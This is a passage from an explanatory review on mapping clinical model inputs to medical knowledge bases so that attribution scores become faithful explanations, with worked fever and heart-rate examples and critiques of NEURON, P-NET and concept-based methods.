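| 4. Context | No paracetamol, cool room | No beta blocker, resting in bed |
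| 5. Concept | Fever (SNOMED CT 386661006) | Tachycardia (SNOMED CT 3424008) |
| 6. Candidate causes | Infection, drug reaction, heatstroke | Fever, low blood pressure, pain, overactive thyroid |
| 7. Choice | Chest infection | Fever for about 12 of the extra beats, low blood pressure for much of the rest |

### Which measurement is it?

Hospitals label measurements with codes from LOINC, an international catalogue of tests and observations. HL7, the organisation behind a widely used standard for exchanging health records, requires code 8310-5 for any body temperature and 8867-4 for any heart rate, each with its unit. The unit can easily be lost before the data reaches a model, because a training table may hold only numbers. Without it, this patient's temperature of 102°F could be misread as 102°C, a fatal temperature.

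The general temperature code also leaves out where the thermometer was. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM, 2023) lists separate codes for the mouth, armpit, rectum, eardrum and bladder, among other places. *Normal Body Temperature* (Geneva, Cuzzo and colleagues, 2019) combined 36 studies of healthy adults and found an average of 35.97 °C in the armpit, 36.57 °C in the mouth and 37.04 °C in the rectum. So a program that has no record of the site may be wrong by a degree.

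Models often receive a patient's highest temperature of the day or average heart rate over 24 hours. HL7 allows its vital-sign codes only for a measurement at one moment, so a calculated value needs its own code.

Even common measurements can be hard to match to a medical terminology. SNOMED International's *Vital Signs panel binding*, a working table, pairs LOINC codes with SNOMED CT concepts. SNOMED CT places "target heart rate", a goal that a doctor sets, under "heart rate", so the table has to exclude it explicitly. The table also pairs the general temperature code with "core body temperature", although hospitals use the general code for armpit readings too. Editors flagged other rows with notes such as "Hierarchy needs clean-up".

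### Is it a fever?

No single temperature separates fever from normal. *Body temperature abnormalities in non-neurological critically ill patients* gives cut-offs of 37.2 °C in the morning and 37.7 °C in the afternoon, based on a study of 148 healthy adults, but 38.3 °C for intensive care. In *Defining fever-related discomfort in children* (2026), specialists tried to agree on a set of statements about feverish children, and only the definition of fever fell short of the required 75% agreement.

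The temperature cut-off for fever depends on age because older people have lower body temperatures. *Screening for COVID-19 in Older Adults* describes a study of hospital patients aged 65 or over in which a cut-off of 37.2 °C caught 78% of influenza cases and one of 37.8 °C caught only 57%. The lower cut-off also flags some healthy adults, because their oral temperatures can reach about 37.4 °C.

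A program could instead compare each patient's temperature with their usual one. Geneva, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Cutoffs for the Diagnosis of Neutropenic Fever*, tried this comparison on 92 hospital admissions for fever in people with too few of the white blood cells that fight bacteria. The average baseline, taken from clinic visits over the previous year, was 36.7 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. Two to three days after admission, 24% still had a fever by the ordinary cut-off of 38.0 °C, compared with 54% by a cut-off two standard deviations above each patient's baseline.

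Geneva and colleagues favour personal cut-offs because these should miss fewer cases, but their results are less clear. A lasting fever by the ordinary cut-off raised the odds of a stay longer than three days about tenfold, although with so few patients the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 62. The study found no reliable link between fever by the two-standard-deviation cut-off and length of stay. The extra cases counted under this looser definition may have been real fevers or ordinary variation.

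The patient's 38.9 °C is a fever by all of these rules. At 37.6 °C the choice of rule would matter. That temperature would not count as a fever in the hypothetical model, whose cut-off is 38.0 °C, but *Approach to Low Body Temperature or Mild Hypothermia in the Geriatric Population* (2026) proposes calling 37.3 to 37.9 °C a low-grade fever in people aged 65 and over. A mapping program should therefore record one finding by the model's cut-off, to explain the model's output, and another by the best clinical rule, to explain the patient's condition.

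### Adding time and context

Turning time-stamped readings into a statement about a period, such as "a fever since noon", requires some medical knowledge. This process is called temporal abstraction, and *A framework for knowledge-based temporal abstraction* (Shahar, 1997) is the standard account of it. Shahar's method produces states ("high"), trends ("rising") and patterns that combine several of these. It requires an estimate of how long a value is likely to persist between readings. For example, if a patient's temperature was above 38.0 °C at noon and at 4 pm, with no readings in between, the program can reasonably treat the fever as continuous.

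The trend is part of the explanation. Since morning, the temperature has risen by 1.7 °C and the heart rate by 34 beats per minute. Fever raises the heart rate by about 7 beats per minute for each degree, so it accounts for about 12 of the 34, and the other 22 or so must have another cause.

Shahar treats a drug as a context, meaning something that changes how the program should interpret other measurements while it lasts. When insulin is acting, for example, a different blood glucose level counts as low. The time of day is also a context. *Fever Incidence Is Much Lower in the Morning than the Evening* reports a large daily cycle in both younger and older emergency patients, so the same rule will detect fewer fevers in the morning.

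Engineers can also do the abstraction before training, so that the model's inputs already have clinical names. In *INTERVenE*, Oded and Shahar (2026) did this with 57,078 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. A program with a diabetes knowledge base converted the first 48 hours of each record into intervals such as "high glucose" or "falling glucose", and a neural network used their start and end times to predict six later complications. Any attribution score then applies to a named state, trend or event.

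The network predicted better than the other methods in the study. But it predicted about as well when Oded and Shahar divided the measurements into ranges without using the medical definitions. The names helped people read the scores but did not make the model more accurate. Oded and Shahar acknowledge that the named scores still describe only the model.

### From a finding to a cause

Next, the program looks up the finding in the knowledge base. SNOMED CT has separate concepts for heart rate, which is a quantity, and fast heart rate, which is an abnormality, and an explanation needs the concept for the abnormality.

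When inputs arrive as column names without codes, the program has to match words. *A Mobile App That Addresses Interpretability Challenges in Machine Learning–Based Diabetes Predictions* (Hendawi, 2023) describes XAI4Diabetes, an app that represents each word as a list of numbers learned from medical texts, so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. If an input could match several concepts, the app also uses the other inputs in the data set and the relationships between the candidate concepts. This helps with ambiguous names, but words used in similar ways can still differ in meaning. For example, "hypothermia" and "hyperthermia" occur in much the same sentences but mean opposite things.

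The program then searches for causal paths between each finding and the predicted outcome. Because the model predicts infection, the paths run from the infection to the signs. The program should also collect other possible causes, such as heatstroke, in which the temperature often exceeds 41 °C, according to *Pyrexia*.

To choose among the causes, the program needs findings that the model may never have received. Suppose the patient is shivering and has cold hands, a wet cough and a blood pressure of 94/52, below the usual 130/75. Shivering and cold hands fit a rising fever and count against heatstroke. The cough suggests a chest infection, and the low blood pressure can account for many of the extra heartbeats.

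The resulting explanation has two parts. The first is that the model's output was 0.60 because the patient has both signs and the model adds extra risk for the combination. The second is that the patient probably has the signs because a chest infection has raised the temperature set point and lowered the blood pressure, and both changes make the heart beat faster. The cough and blood pressure belong only in the second part. Citing them as reasons for the 0.60 would be plausible but unfaithful, because neither is an input to the model.

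### The same patient on a different drug

Suppose the patient takes a beta blocker, and the heart rate is 92 instead of 118. The model outputs 0.30, its estimate for fever alone. Relative to the population average, the attribution scores are 0.257 for fever and −0.107 for heart rate.

A naive mapping turns a heart rate of 92 into "normal heart rate" and looks up what that implies. The resulting explanation might be, "The normal heart rate lowers the risk, because the circulation is not under strain." The model did lower its risk estimate because of the heart rate, but the reason given is wrong. The patient's blood pressure is still 94/52, and a beta blocker has held back the heart's response. A program that checked the medication list would have recorded "heart rate 92 on a beta blocker" and found no support for the claim that the circulation is not under strain. The doctor would then learn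 that the model had counted the pulse as evidence against an infection when it was poor evidence either way.

Paracetamol causes the same kind of mistake. If the patient took some at 2 pm, the 4 pm readings might be 37.5 °C and 112 beats per minute. The model then outputs 0.15, the population average, with attributions of −0.1125 for temperature and +0.1125 for heart rate. A naive explanation would be that the patient has no fever, which makes infection less likely. A better mapping would keep the noon reading of 38.1 °C and mark the later one as affected by the drug.

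Such cases are common. In Geneva and colleagues' study, 80% of patients were on scheduled paracetamol, which also makes it harder to tell how many of their fevers had really gone.

Mapping inputs to a knowledge base can't correct the model's output. If the model doesn't receive the medication list, it will give the same estimate whether or not a drug explains the reading, and the most an explanation can do is warn the doctor.

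### Inputs that fit no single concept

Some inputs stand for several causes at once. "Age" matches one concept in any terminology, but it may predict death because of frailty, weaker immunity, other diseases or a decision to limit treatment. Choosing one of these paths would be a guess unless the patient's other findings supported it. The program should list the candidate paths without dividing age's attribution score among them.

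Engineers also combine inputs before training. The shock index, for example, is heart rate divided by systolic (upper) blood pressure. For the original patient it is 118/94, or 1.26. For someone on a beta blocker with a heart rate of 75 and a systolic pressure of 60, it is 1.25. A high attribution score for the index doesn't distinguish the first patient's racing heart from the second's dangerously low blood pressure.

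The program can recover the parts if someone has kept the formula. Relative to a person with a heart rate of 75 and a pressure of 130, logarithms split the first patient's higher index into two pieces:

$$\ln\frac{118/94}{75/130}=\ln\frac{118}{75}+\ln\frac{130}{94}=0.45+0.32$$

About 58% of the difference comes from the heart rate and 42% from the blood pressure.

Principal components are harder to interpret. Each is a weighted sum of many inputs, chosen to capture as much of the variation among patients as possible, and no terminology has a concept for "0.5 × temperature + 0.4 × heart rate − 0.6 × blood pressure". It is usually best to treat the weighting as part of the model and calculate attribution scores for the original inputs.

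Starting from coded concepts does not prevent this problem. *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) condenses the SNOMED CT codes for each hospital admission into 32 numbers that reflect where the codes lie in SNOMED CT's hierarchy. These numbers give the model medical information, but none has a clinical name, so a high attribution score for any one of them would explain nothing. The system also counts the codes in each broad category, and these counts have names.

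### Missing values and staff decisions

Filling in missing values can give the program a finding that the patient never had. Chandrasekaran and colleagues replaced missing numerical inputs with the median, as many teams do. If nobody measured a patient's clotting time, the model still receives a typical one, and an attribution method will score it. An explanation that mentioned the patient's "normal clotting" would describe an invented value. Where a patient had no SNOMED CT information, the researchers entered zeros, so a patient without a condition gets the same input as one whose condition nobody coded.

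HL7 requires a reason when a required vital sign is missing, and a mapping program should keep that reason. The program should also map a doctor's order for a test and the test's result to different concepts, because the timing of a test can predict survival better than its result does.

A classifier can identify a disease from signs of its treatment. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes X-ray classifiers that were supposed to detect a collapsed lung but relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after finding the collapse. In a knowledge base, the causal path runs from the collapsed lung to the doctor's decision and then to the drain. A program that looked only for a link between "chest drain" and "collapsed lung" would find one and present the shortcut as sound medical reasoning.

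### When the outcome is only a label

The predicted outcome also has to be matched to an entry in the knowledge base. Many models learn from billing codes because hospitals already have them, but a billing code records what someone wrote down and charged for, which may differ from the patient's actual condition. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals Using Clinical vs Claims Data* (Rhee et al., 2017) compared explicit sepsis codes with doctors' reviews of full medical records. The codes identified only 32% of the patients with sepsis, and about 75% of the patients with a sepsis code had sepsis.

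A model trained on those codes predicts who will receive a code. Fever can raise the chance of receiving one because it is a sign of sepsis, or because it prompts a doctor to consider sepsis and write the word in the notes. An explanation that covers only the biology leaves out fever's effect on the doctor. Rhee and colleagues also found that sepsis rose by about 10% a year according to the codes, but hardly at all according to consistent clinical criteria. A model given the year of admission might therefore predict a higher risk for later patients that no change in the body would explain.

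Mapping the outcome to "sepsis code assigned" avoids the false claim but makes the explanation less useful. A better remedy is to train on an outcome closer to the disease. Oded and Shahar used laboratory results to define most of the complications they studied, though these results still depend on someone ordering the test.

### Finding concepts in pixels and words

An image classifier's inputs are pixels, which no knowledge base describes. Before matching them to entries, someone has to find out which recognisable concepts the classifier uses. Karimi regards finding these concepts as a necessary complement to finding causal structure.

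Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, start from examples. To test whether a melanoma classifier uses a bluish-white veil over a mole, a researcher collects images with and without the veil, runs them through the network and records the activity in one layer. A simple linear classifier then finds the direction in that activity that best separates the two groups. This direction is the concept's vector, *v*. For a new image *x*, the sensitivity of the output to the concept is

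$$S(x)=\nabla h\bigl(f(x)\bigr)\cdot v$$

where *f*(*x*) is the activity in the layer, *h* is the rest of the network and ∇*h* is the gradient of its output. A positive value means that moving the activity a little towards "veil" raises the melanoma output.

The calculation always produces a vector, even if the network does not represent the concept. If most veiled moles in the examples are also dark, the vector will partly represent darkness. Angus Nicolson and colleagues found in *Explaining Explainability* (2025) that vectors for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers, mixed up with related concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears. DeGrave considered using the method to audit medical classifiers but decided against it because of doubts about its validity.

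In a concept bottleneck model, one network estimates a fixed list of concepts, such as "asymmetrical" and "several colours", and a simple second model predicts the diagnosis from those estimates alone. A doctor can correct a wrong estimate and see how the diagnosis changes. DeGrave had not seen any of these models in clinical use by 2024.

The weakness of these models is leakage. The first network usually outputs probabilities, and their exact values can carry extra information. It might output 0.62 for "asymmetrical" on photographs from one clinic and 0.61 on similar ones from another. If the first clinic treats more cancer, the second model can use that difference to predict cancer, and attributing the prediction to asymmetry would be false. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits.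 A model given only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" could tell odd from even well above chance on digits that were neither.

Rounding each concept to yes or no removes much of the hidden information, but it can make predictions worse when the list omits something important. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Enrico Parisini and colleagues measured leakage directly. At every setting they tried, they found a substantial amount in concept embedding models, which represent each concept with many numbers.

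Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without a predefined list. Each is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a few active units at a time. A person or language model names each of these units, called features, by looking at the inputs that activate it most. But in 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that only about 30% of a large autoencoder's features recurred when they trained it on the same language model and data from different random starting points. In another 2025 study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders to detect known concepts in 113 data sets and found that simpler methods generally did as well or better.

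These results suggest that an autoencoder is better suited to suggesting concepts than to proving that a model uses them. When the input is text, an internal feature that responds to the word "fever" may also respond to "no fever" or "her son had a fever", so a researcher should test it on such phrases before matching it to the patient's condition.

### Doctors naming what changed

In another approach, a computer alters images and experts name the differences. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues applied it to five skin-cancer classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). For each classifier, they trained networks to redraw a photograph in two versions, one that the classifier would classify as benign and one as malignant. They designed the training so that a network would change only what affected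 the classifier's output. Two dermatologists, who did not know which version was which, then independently described the differences in thousands of pairs in their own words.

Doctors and all but one of the classifiers treated a darker mole as a sign of malignancy. The exception was ModelDerm on close-up images from a dermatoscope, a kind of image it had not been trained on. Darkness was the most frequently noted difference for every classifier. Several classifiers also used the number of colours in the mole, as dermatologists do.

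Other differences had little to do with the mole. Hair and skin texture affected some classifiers, and brown spots on the surrounding skin made some more likely to predict "benign" and others "malignant". Darker surrounding skin was associated with "malignant" predictions, most prominently for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. It was impossible to tell from the altered images whether this came from skin tone or lighting, but either would be a problem for patients with dark skin.

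DeGrave and colleagues checked one finding without the image-generating networks. The dermatologists had noticed pinker skin in some of the altered images, so the team shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images by a fixed formula. A pinker tint lowered one classifier's estimate of cancer and raised another's, as the altered images had suggested. This is strong evidence that colour affects these classifiers' estimates, but no comparable tool could add or remove a pigment pattern without changing anything else.

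Experts can name only what they can see and describe, so a classifier might rely on a pattern that neither dermatologist noticed. Agreement with experts is also a poor sign of accuracy. Of the five classifiers, the one that agreed most with the dermatologists about which version looked more malignant was not the best at detecting melanoma.

Later work has improved the images. Experts found the altered eye scans in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) realistic. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026), three other classifiers responded to altered tumour images in the intended direction, so the changes are less likely to have exploited a quirk of one model. But all three were trained on the same collection of tumour images, so they could rely on the same shortcut.

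### How accurate is automatic mapping?

Programs that match medical terms to codes still make many errors in published tests. In the 2024 SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge, teams wrote programs to find clinical terms in hospital discharge notes and match them to the right concepts. For each concept, the score was the amount of text that the program and human annotators both marked, divided by the amount that either marked. The winning program, which relied mainly on a dictionary of phrases, averaged about 0.42 and beat entries built on language models.

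Language models are poor at recalling codes from memory. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (2024), Ali Soroush and colleagues gave language models the official descriptions of billing codes and asked for the codes. A lookup table would have returned every code correctly, but GPT-4, the best model tested, was exactly right for 46% of codes in an older US diagnosis system and 34% in its replacement.

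A model matches inputs to entries more accurately when it chooses from a list of candidates. In *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations by large language models*, Daniel Hier and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to match descriptions of symptoms to terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology. It was right 62% of the time unaided, and 85% of the time when a search program first supplied likely candidates. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and would probably do better, but it still makes sense to have a search program supply candidates for them to choose from.

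If matching is 85% accurate, a model with 40 inputs would have about six wrong matches. That is too many to leave unchecked, but a person only has to check the 40 matches once for each model. Deciding whether a reading is a fever, and whether a drug has changed it, has to be automatic because it is repeated for every patient.

### Catching mapping errors

The easiest check is whether the values are possible. Before cleaning, the 12,841 intensive-care stays that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used had an average systolic blood pressure of 81, with a standard deviation of 747. A single mistyped value in the tens of thousands could produce a spread that large. Comparing each column's range with the expected range for the concept it was matched to would also catch Fahrenheit readings labelled as Celsius, and a "heart rate" column that holds target heart rates.

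To check the names, two people or programs can map the inputs separately and examine every disagreement. Another check is to show a clinician the description of the chosen concept, without the original column name, and ask which input it fits. Neither check helps if the column's documentation is wrong, so it also makes sense to compare some values with the patients' original charts.

Timestamps can show which inputs come after the diagnosis. If most chest drains in the data are recorded after the first note of a collapsed lung, the drain cannot be an early sign of it.

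Engineers can also compare the knowledge base with the model's behaviour. If an entry implies that infection raises temperature, they can raise the temperature in a set of records and see whether the predicted risk of infection goes up. If the risk falls, the mapping may be wrong, but colliders or patterns of care can also cause this. Someone should find the reason before the program explains anything to a doctor.

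A tester can check whether the program uses context by adding a beta blocker to a patient's record and changing nothing else. If the model has no medication input, its output will stay the same, but the explanation of a normal pulse should change.

Finally, they can add a column of random numbers with a medical-sounding name such as "thermal index". The right result is "no match". A program that always picks the nearest concept will return something like "body temperature" and then use accurate facts about fever to explain the random numbers.

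## What have systems that combine attributions with knowledge achieved?

Some systems look up facts in a knowledge base after the model has made its prediction, some give the model domain knowledge as extra inputs, and others use that knowledge to decide which parts of a neural network may connect to each other. The results are hard to compare because researchers measured different things, such as how accurately the model predicted or how highly people rated the text of the explanations. Few checked whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

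### Looking up knowledge after the prediction

*Knowledge-based XAI through CBR* (Weber, Shrestha and Johs, 2021) starts from the idea that explaining a decision takes more varied information than making it. (Case-based reasoning, or CBR, solves a new problem by finding similar old ones.) A bank's model may need only three facts about an applicant to decide on a loan, but the applicant, a loan officer and a regulator may each want to know things those facts don't cover.

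In the first step of the method, people who know the subject define a fixed set of explanations, each covering one or more of the model's predictions. A separate program then tries to choose the right explanation for each prediction by comparing the model's input and output with those of earlier cases. This usually works badly, so in the second step people use domain knowledge to propose extra variables and keep the ones that make the choice more accurate.

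They tried this on three small problems. For a program that recommends citations for scientific articles, there were two explanations to choose from, and two extra variables raised accuracy from 63.4% to 72.6% on 100 cases. For a network that recognises dogs in photographs, there were 12 explanations, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36% on 120 cases. For a network that approves or rejects loans, there were 15 explanations, and the extra variables raised accuracy by about 23% from a starting 53.5% on 54 cases.

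The loan result does little to support the idea behind the method. Weber and colleagues created 29 extra variables, and the helpful ones included "credit score below 650 and loan approved" and "debt payments above 75% of income and loan approved". These only recombine the inputs and the decision, which the program already had. The explanations were also rules about the same inputs and decision, for example that an applicant with no job and a less than excellent credit score is rejected. This suggests that the improvement came from putting existing information in a more convenient form rather than from adding outside knowledge.

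The most helpful single variable for the photographs was similarity to a typical picture of a frog, which raised accuracy from 24% to 32.5%. This information came from outside the data, which contained no frogs. But each explanation was a pair of dog photographs that the network had misclassified, and the researchers had decided which pair was correct by calculating how similar the images were. Frog similarity used the same kind of calculation, and that may be the only reason it helped, since similarity to a frog seems unlikely to explain anything about a dog.

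Weber and colleagues call the gains modest and do not describe any of the studies as a complete real-world case. Even perfect accuracy would show only that the program always chose the explanation the researchers had assigned. The researchers did not check whether the loan network had followed the rule in that explanation.

XAI4Diabetes, the app that matches column names to medical concepts, uses its knowledge base mainly as a glossary. It predicts a patient's risk of diabetes and shows LIME scores for the prediction. For a 60-year-old woman with an estimated risk of 83%, body mass index has the largest score, followed by blood glucose. A doctor who doesn't recognise the input "alopecia" can tap it to read a definition (hair loss) and follow a link to a medical source. The definition doesn't explain why hair loss is associated with diabetes or how the model used that input.

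Hendawi surveyed ten physicians who had tried the app on four patient cases. All ten agreed that the predictions were reasonable and that the app explained complex medical terms well enough. Six agreed that it helped them understand how the model produced its predictions, two disagreed and two were neutral. Eight agreed that it increased their trust in AI predictions, including at least two who did not agree that it helped them understand how the model produced them. The survey did not include a version of the app with scores but no knowledge base, so it can't show what the knowledge contributed.

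Treatment guidelines can provide advice as well as definitions. Chari's *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* describes a system for people with type 2 diabetes who are at risk of kidney disease. After a model estimates the risk, a language model uses an American guideline for diabetes care to answer questions about the important inputs, the patient's drugs and the laboratory results. Adding knowledge from medical terminologies made the answers more precise, though accuracy varied between groups of diseases. Clinicians who saw the system wanted explanations to focus more on what they could do. A guideline can tell them what to do about a high reading, but that advice doesn't depend on how the model used the reading.

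Doctor XAI, which Cecilia Panigutti, Alan Perotti and Dino Pedreschi introduced in 2020, instead uses medical knowledge to explain what the model did. The model is a network that predicts a patient's next diagnoses from the codes recorded at earlier visits. Like LIME, Doctor XAI tests the model on altered copies of the case, but it fits a decision tree to the results and uses a medical hierarchy to remove closely related diagnoses together. If a record contained two codes for nearly the same kind of heart failure, removing only one would hardly change the prediction, so heart failure would look unimportant. Panigutti and colleagues report that using the hierarchy and the timing of visits improved the explanations. These explanations still describe only the model and do not cover how one disease leads to another.

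### Giving the model the knowledge as input

NEURON adds knowledge from SNOMED CT before the model makes its prediction. It predicts whether intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, using MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. Patients died in 1,879 of the 12,841 stays. The basic version uses 18 inputs, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and drugs from the first day. A second version adds 32 numbers that reflect where the patient's codes lie in the SNOMED CT hierarchy, and a third also adds counts of the codes in each broad category.

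Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the three versions with four kinds of model. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Kind of model | 18 inputs | With position in the hierarchy | With category counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
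| Neural network | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoder | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The improvement is large and consistent, and it held up when the researchers removed a 38.4% overlap between the patients in the training and test data. This lowered the AUC by 0.01 to 0.06 but did not change the ranking of the three versions. Even so, the most sensitive model identified only 40% of the patients who died.

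It is less clear that medical knowledge caused the improvement. The larger versions received both the patients' diagnoses and information about how diagnoses are related, while the basic version received neither. The diagnoses alone should help to predict death, even without information about how they are related. A fairer comparison would give the basic version the same codes as plain yes-or-no inputs, or scramble the hierarchy and see whether accuracy falls. Timing may also be a problem, because hospital coders assign the diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV after the patient has left. If NEURON used these codes, they could include complications that arose after the first day, which no doctor would know about when making the prediction.

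NEURON then uses a language model to write an explanation from the attribution scores, the patient's SNOMED CT entries, a hand-made list of danger thresholds for the 18 inputs, and passages from the clinical notes. A second language model rated the explanations from 0 to 1. Over 30 runs, they averaged 0.85, compared with 0.50 for SHAP scores turned into simple text. No clinicians rated them, though the researchers plan to ask some.

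The judge rated the written explanations 0.87 for faithfulness and the SHAP scores only 0.51. This casts doubt on the judge, because the explanations depend on those scores for their account of what the model did and so can hardly be more faithful to it. The judge may have rewarded fluent writing and medical detail. By a stricter count, the explanations gave the correct name, value and direction for only 61% of the items they should have covered.

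One published explanation mixes its sources. It mentions that the patient vomited blood and has cancer, details that apparently come from the notes, which the model doesn't receive. It also advises doctors to keep up the patient's oxygen level and watch the kidneys. The advice is sensible, but the attribution scores provide no evidence for it. The 32 hierarchy numbers have no clinical names and appear only as a single combined item, so the explanation leaves out part of what made the predictions more accurate.

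### Wiring a network like a cell

In an ordinary neural network, every unit in one layer can connect to every unit in the next. Biologists have built networks in which each unit stands for a gene or a pathway, meaning a group of molecules that work together on some task in the cell. They keep only the connections that a biological database supports. *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* gives the rule for the weight between unit *i* and unit *j* in the next layer:

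$$W_{ji}=\begin{cases}\text{learned from the data} & \text{if } i \text{ is a child of } j \text{ in the hierarchy}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

DCell, which Jianzhu Ma and colleagues introduced in 2018, predicts how fast yeast will grow after some of its genes are deleted. According to *Technologies for whole‐cell modeling*, it contains 2,527 subsystems of the cell, and its builders trained it on millions of yeast genotypes. For example, if deleting a gene produces a high output from the units for DNA repair, a researcher can infer that the deletion affects DNA repair. *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine* reports that DCell predicts about as well as an unconstrained network.

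In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to patients. Their network, P-NET, uses the mutations in a prostate tumour to predict whether it is a primary tumour or a treatment-resistant cancer that has spread. Its connections are based on 3,007 pathways in the Reactome database. On data from 1,013 patients, it reached an AUC of 0.93. An ordinary network with the same number of weights had a lower average AUC at every sample size, although the difference was statistically significant only for samples of up to 500.

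An attribution method then scored each gene and pathway in P-NET. One high-scoring gene was MDM4, whose role in resistance to treatment was not well understood. Elmarakeby and colleagues tested it in the laboratory. In a screen of 17,255 gene sequences, extra MDM4 was associated with resistance to a common prostate cancer drug. Disabling the gene made cancer cells multiply more slowly. A drug that blocks MDM4 and the related MDM2 worked better on cells with a normal TP53 gene. This fits the known mechanism, in which MDM4 suppresses the protein that TP53 encodes.

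These interventions are strong evidence about MDM4, but they did not test the wiring. Extra copies of MDM4 were much more common in the resistant tumours in the original data, so a simple comparison of the two groups might have identified the same gene.

The wiring in P-NET also contains less biology than it may seem to. A connection records that a gene belongs to a pathway, or that a pathway is part of a broader process, but not whether the gene speeds the process up or slows it down, or what happens first. A highlighted route from a gene to a pathway to a broader process is therefore a series of increasingly general categories rather than a mechanism.

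### Explanations that change between training runs

Several routes in a pathway-wired network may carry much the same information, so the random weights that training starts from can determine which route the network uses. *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* had already identified this problem in a similar kind of network. It also identified a second problem, which is that databases give some genes and pathways far more connections than others.

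Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. Accuracy stayed about the same, and many units kept similar importance scores, but other scores changed considerably. In two layers, the top unit in the published network ranked second in the retrained ones. DTox, another biology-inspired network, was much less stable. The correlation between the scores from two runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so one run could rank the units in almost the opposite order to another. They also reviewed 25 biology-inspired models and found that only one had been trained repeatedly by its developers.

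To measure the effect of the wiring, Esser-Skala and Fortelny gave P-NET artificial data in which every input predicted the outcome perfectly. All the inputs were then equally informative, so any difference in importance had to come from the wiring. The importance scores differed clearly, and the differences were similar in every run. Next they shuffled the real patients' outcomes, which left nothing to learn. P-NET's accuracy dropped to chance, but its importance scores still correlated at 0.48 with the scores from the unshuffled data.

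They therefore compared each unit's score with its score on shuffled outcomes. In prostate cancer, MDM4 and AR, the gene for the receptor that responds to male hormones, stayed important, but TP53 did not. They then trained P-NET on four kinds of cancer. The original scores were similar for all four, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.83, which suggests that much of the explanation did not depend on the disease. After the correction, the correlations fell to between −0.02 and 0.47.

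The correction could also remove real biological signal. TP53 has many connections in the databases partly because it matters in many cancers and biologists have studied it intensively. A low corrected score means that the patients' data added little to the importance TP53 already had from the network's wiring, but TP53 may still be important in prostate cancer.

### Real wiring against random wiring

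A network with fewer connections has fewer weights to fit, which helps when there are only a few hundred patients. P-NET might therefore beat an ordinary network because it has fewer connections, even if the biology behind them is irrelevant. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, tested this on 15 published models. They replaced the database's connections with the same number of random ones and ran both versions 20 times.

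None of the 15 models predicted significantly better with the real pathways than with the random ones, and three predicted significantly worse. The table gives some of the results. The measures differ between models, but higher is always better.

| Model | Measure | Real pathways | Random connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887–0.896 |
| PINNet | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| DeepKEGG | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
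| PathDNN | Share of variance explained | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | Ranking of survival times | 0.632 | 0.645 |

The differences are tiny, and even the significant ones hardly matter in practice. The real pathways gave no measurable advantage. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that the databases leave out many important genes, and that a fixed list of pathways can't represent a process that changes as the disease develops.

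They also compared the explanations. Of the 100 most important inputs in DeepKEGG, 21 were already known to be linked to tumours, compared with 20 in the randomly wired version. This suggests that researchers can find relevant genes without the pathways. But it does not test the pathway units, which are the main reason for building such a network. Random wiring doesn't change which gene an input represents, but it makes a unit's label, such as "cell cycle", meaningless because the unit's connections then come from random genes.

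Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of P-NET's developers, have since rebuilt the network in *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*. The rebuilt network was about as accurate as a randomly wired one, and it ranked genes less consistently from run to run than simpler methods such as random forests. However, its pathway scores were much more stable than the scores of the corresponding units in the random network. The team takes this as a sign that the connections represent real biology.

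Stability is weak evidence for that conclusion. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found reproducible scores even when P-NET had nothing to learn, because the network's wiring gives the same well-connected units high scores every time. Also, if Glettig and colleagues drew new random connections for each run, the units in the random network would have had different inputs each time, so their scores could hardly have been stable. Repeating the comparison with shuffled outcomes would show how much of the stability comes from the data.

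Glettig and colleagues offer better evidence from a task with a known answer. They trained the network to detect whether cancer cells have a mutation in TP53. The most important gene was MDM2, which regulates TP53, and several of the top pathways involve TP53's response to damaged DNA. But another pathway near the top was the movement of AMPA receptors, which are best known for carrying signals between nerve cells. A researcher who didn't know the answer would have no obvious reason to trust one result and doubt the other.

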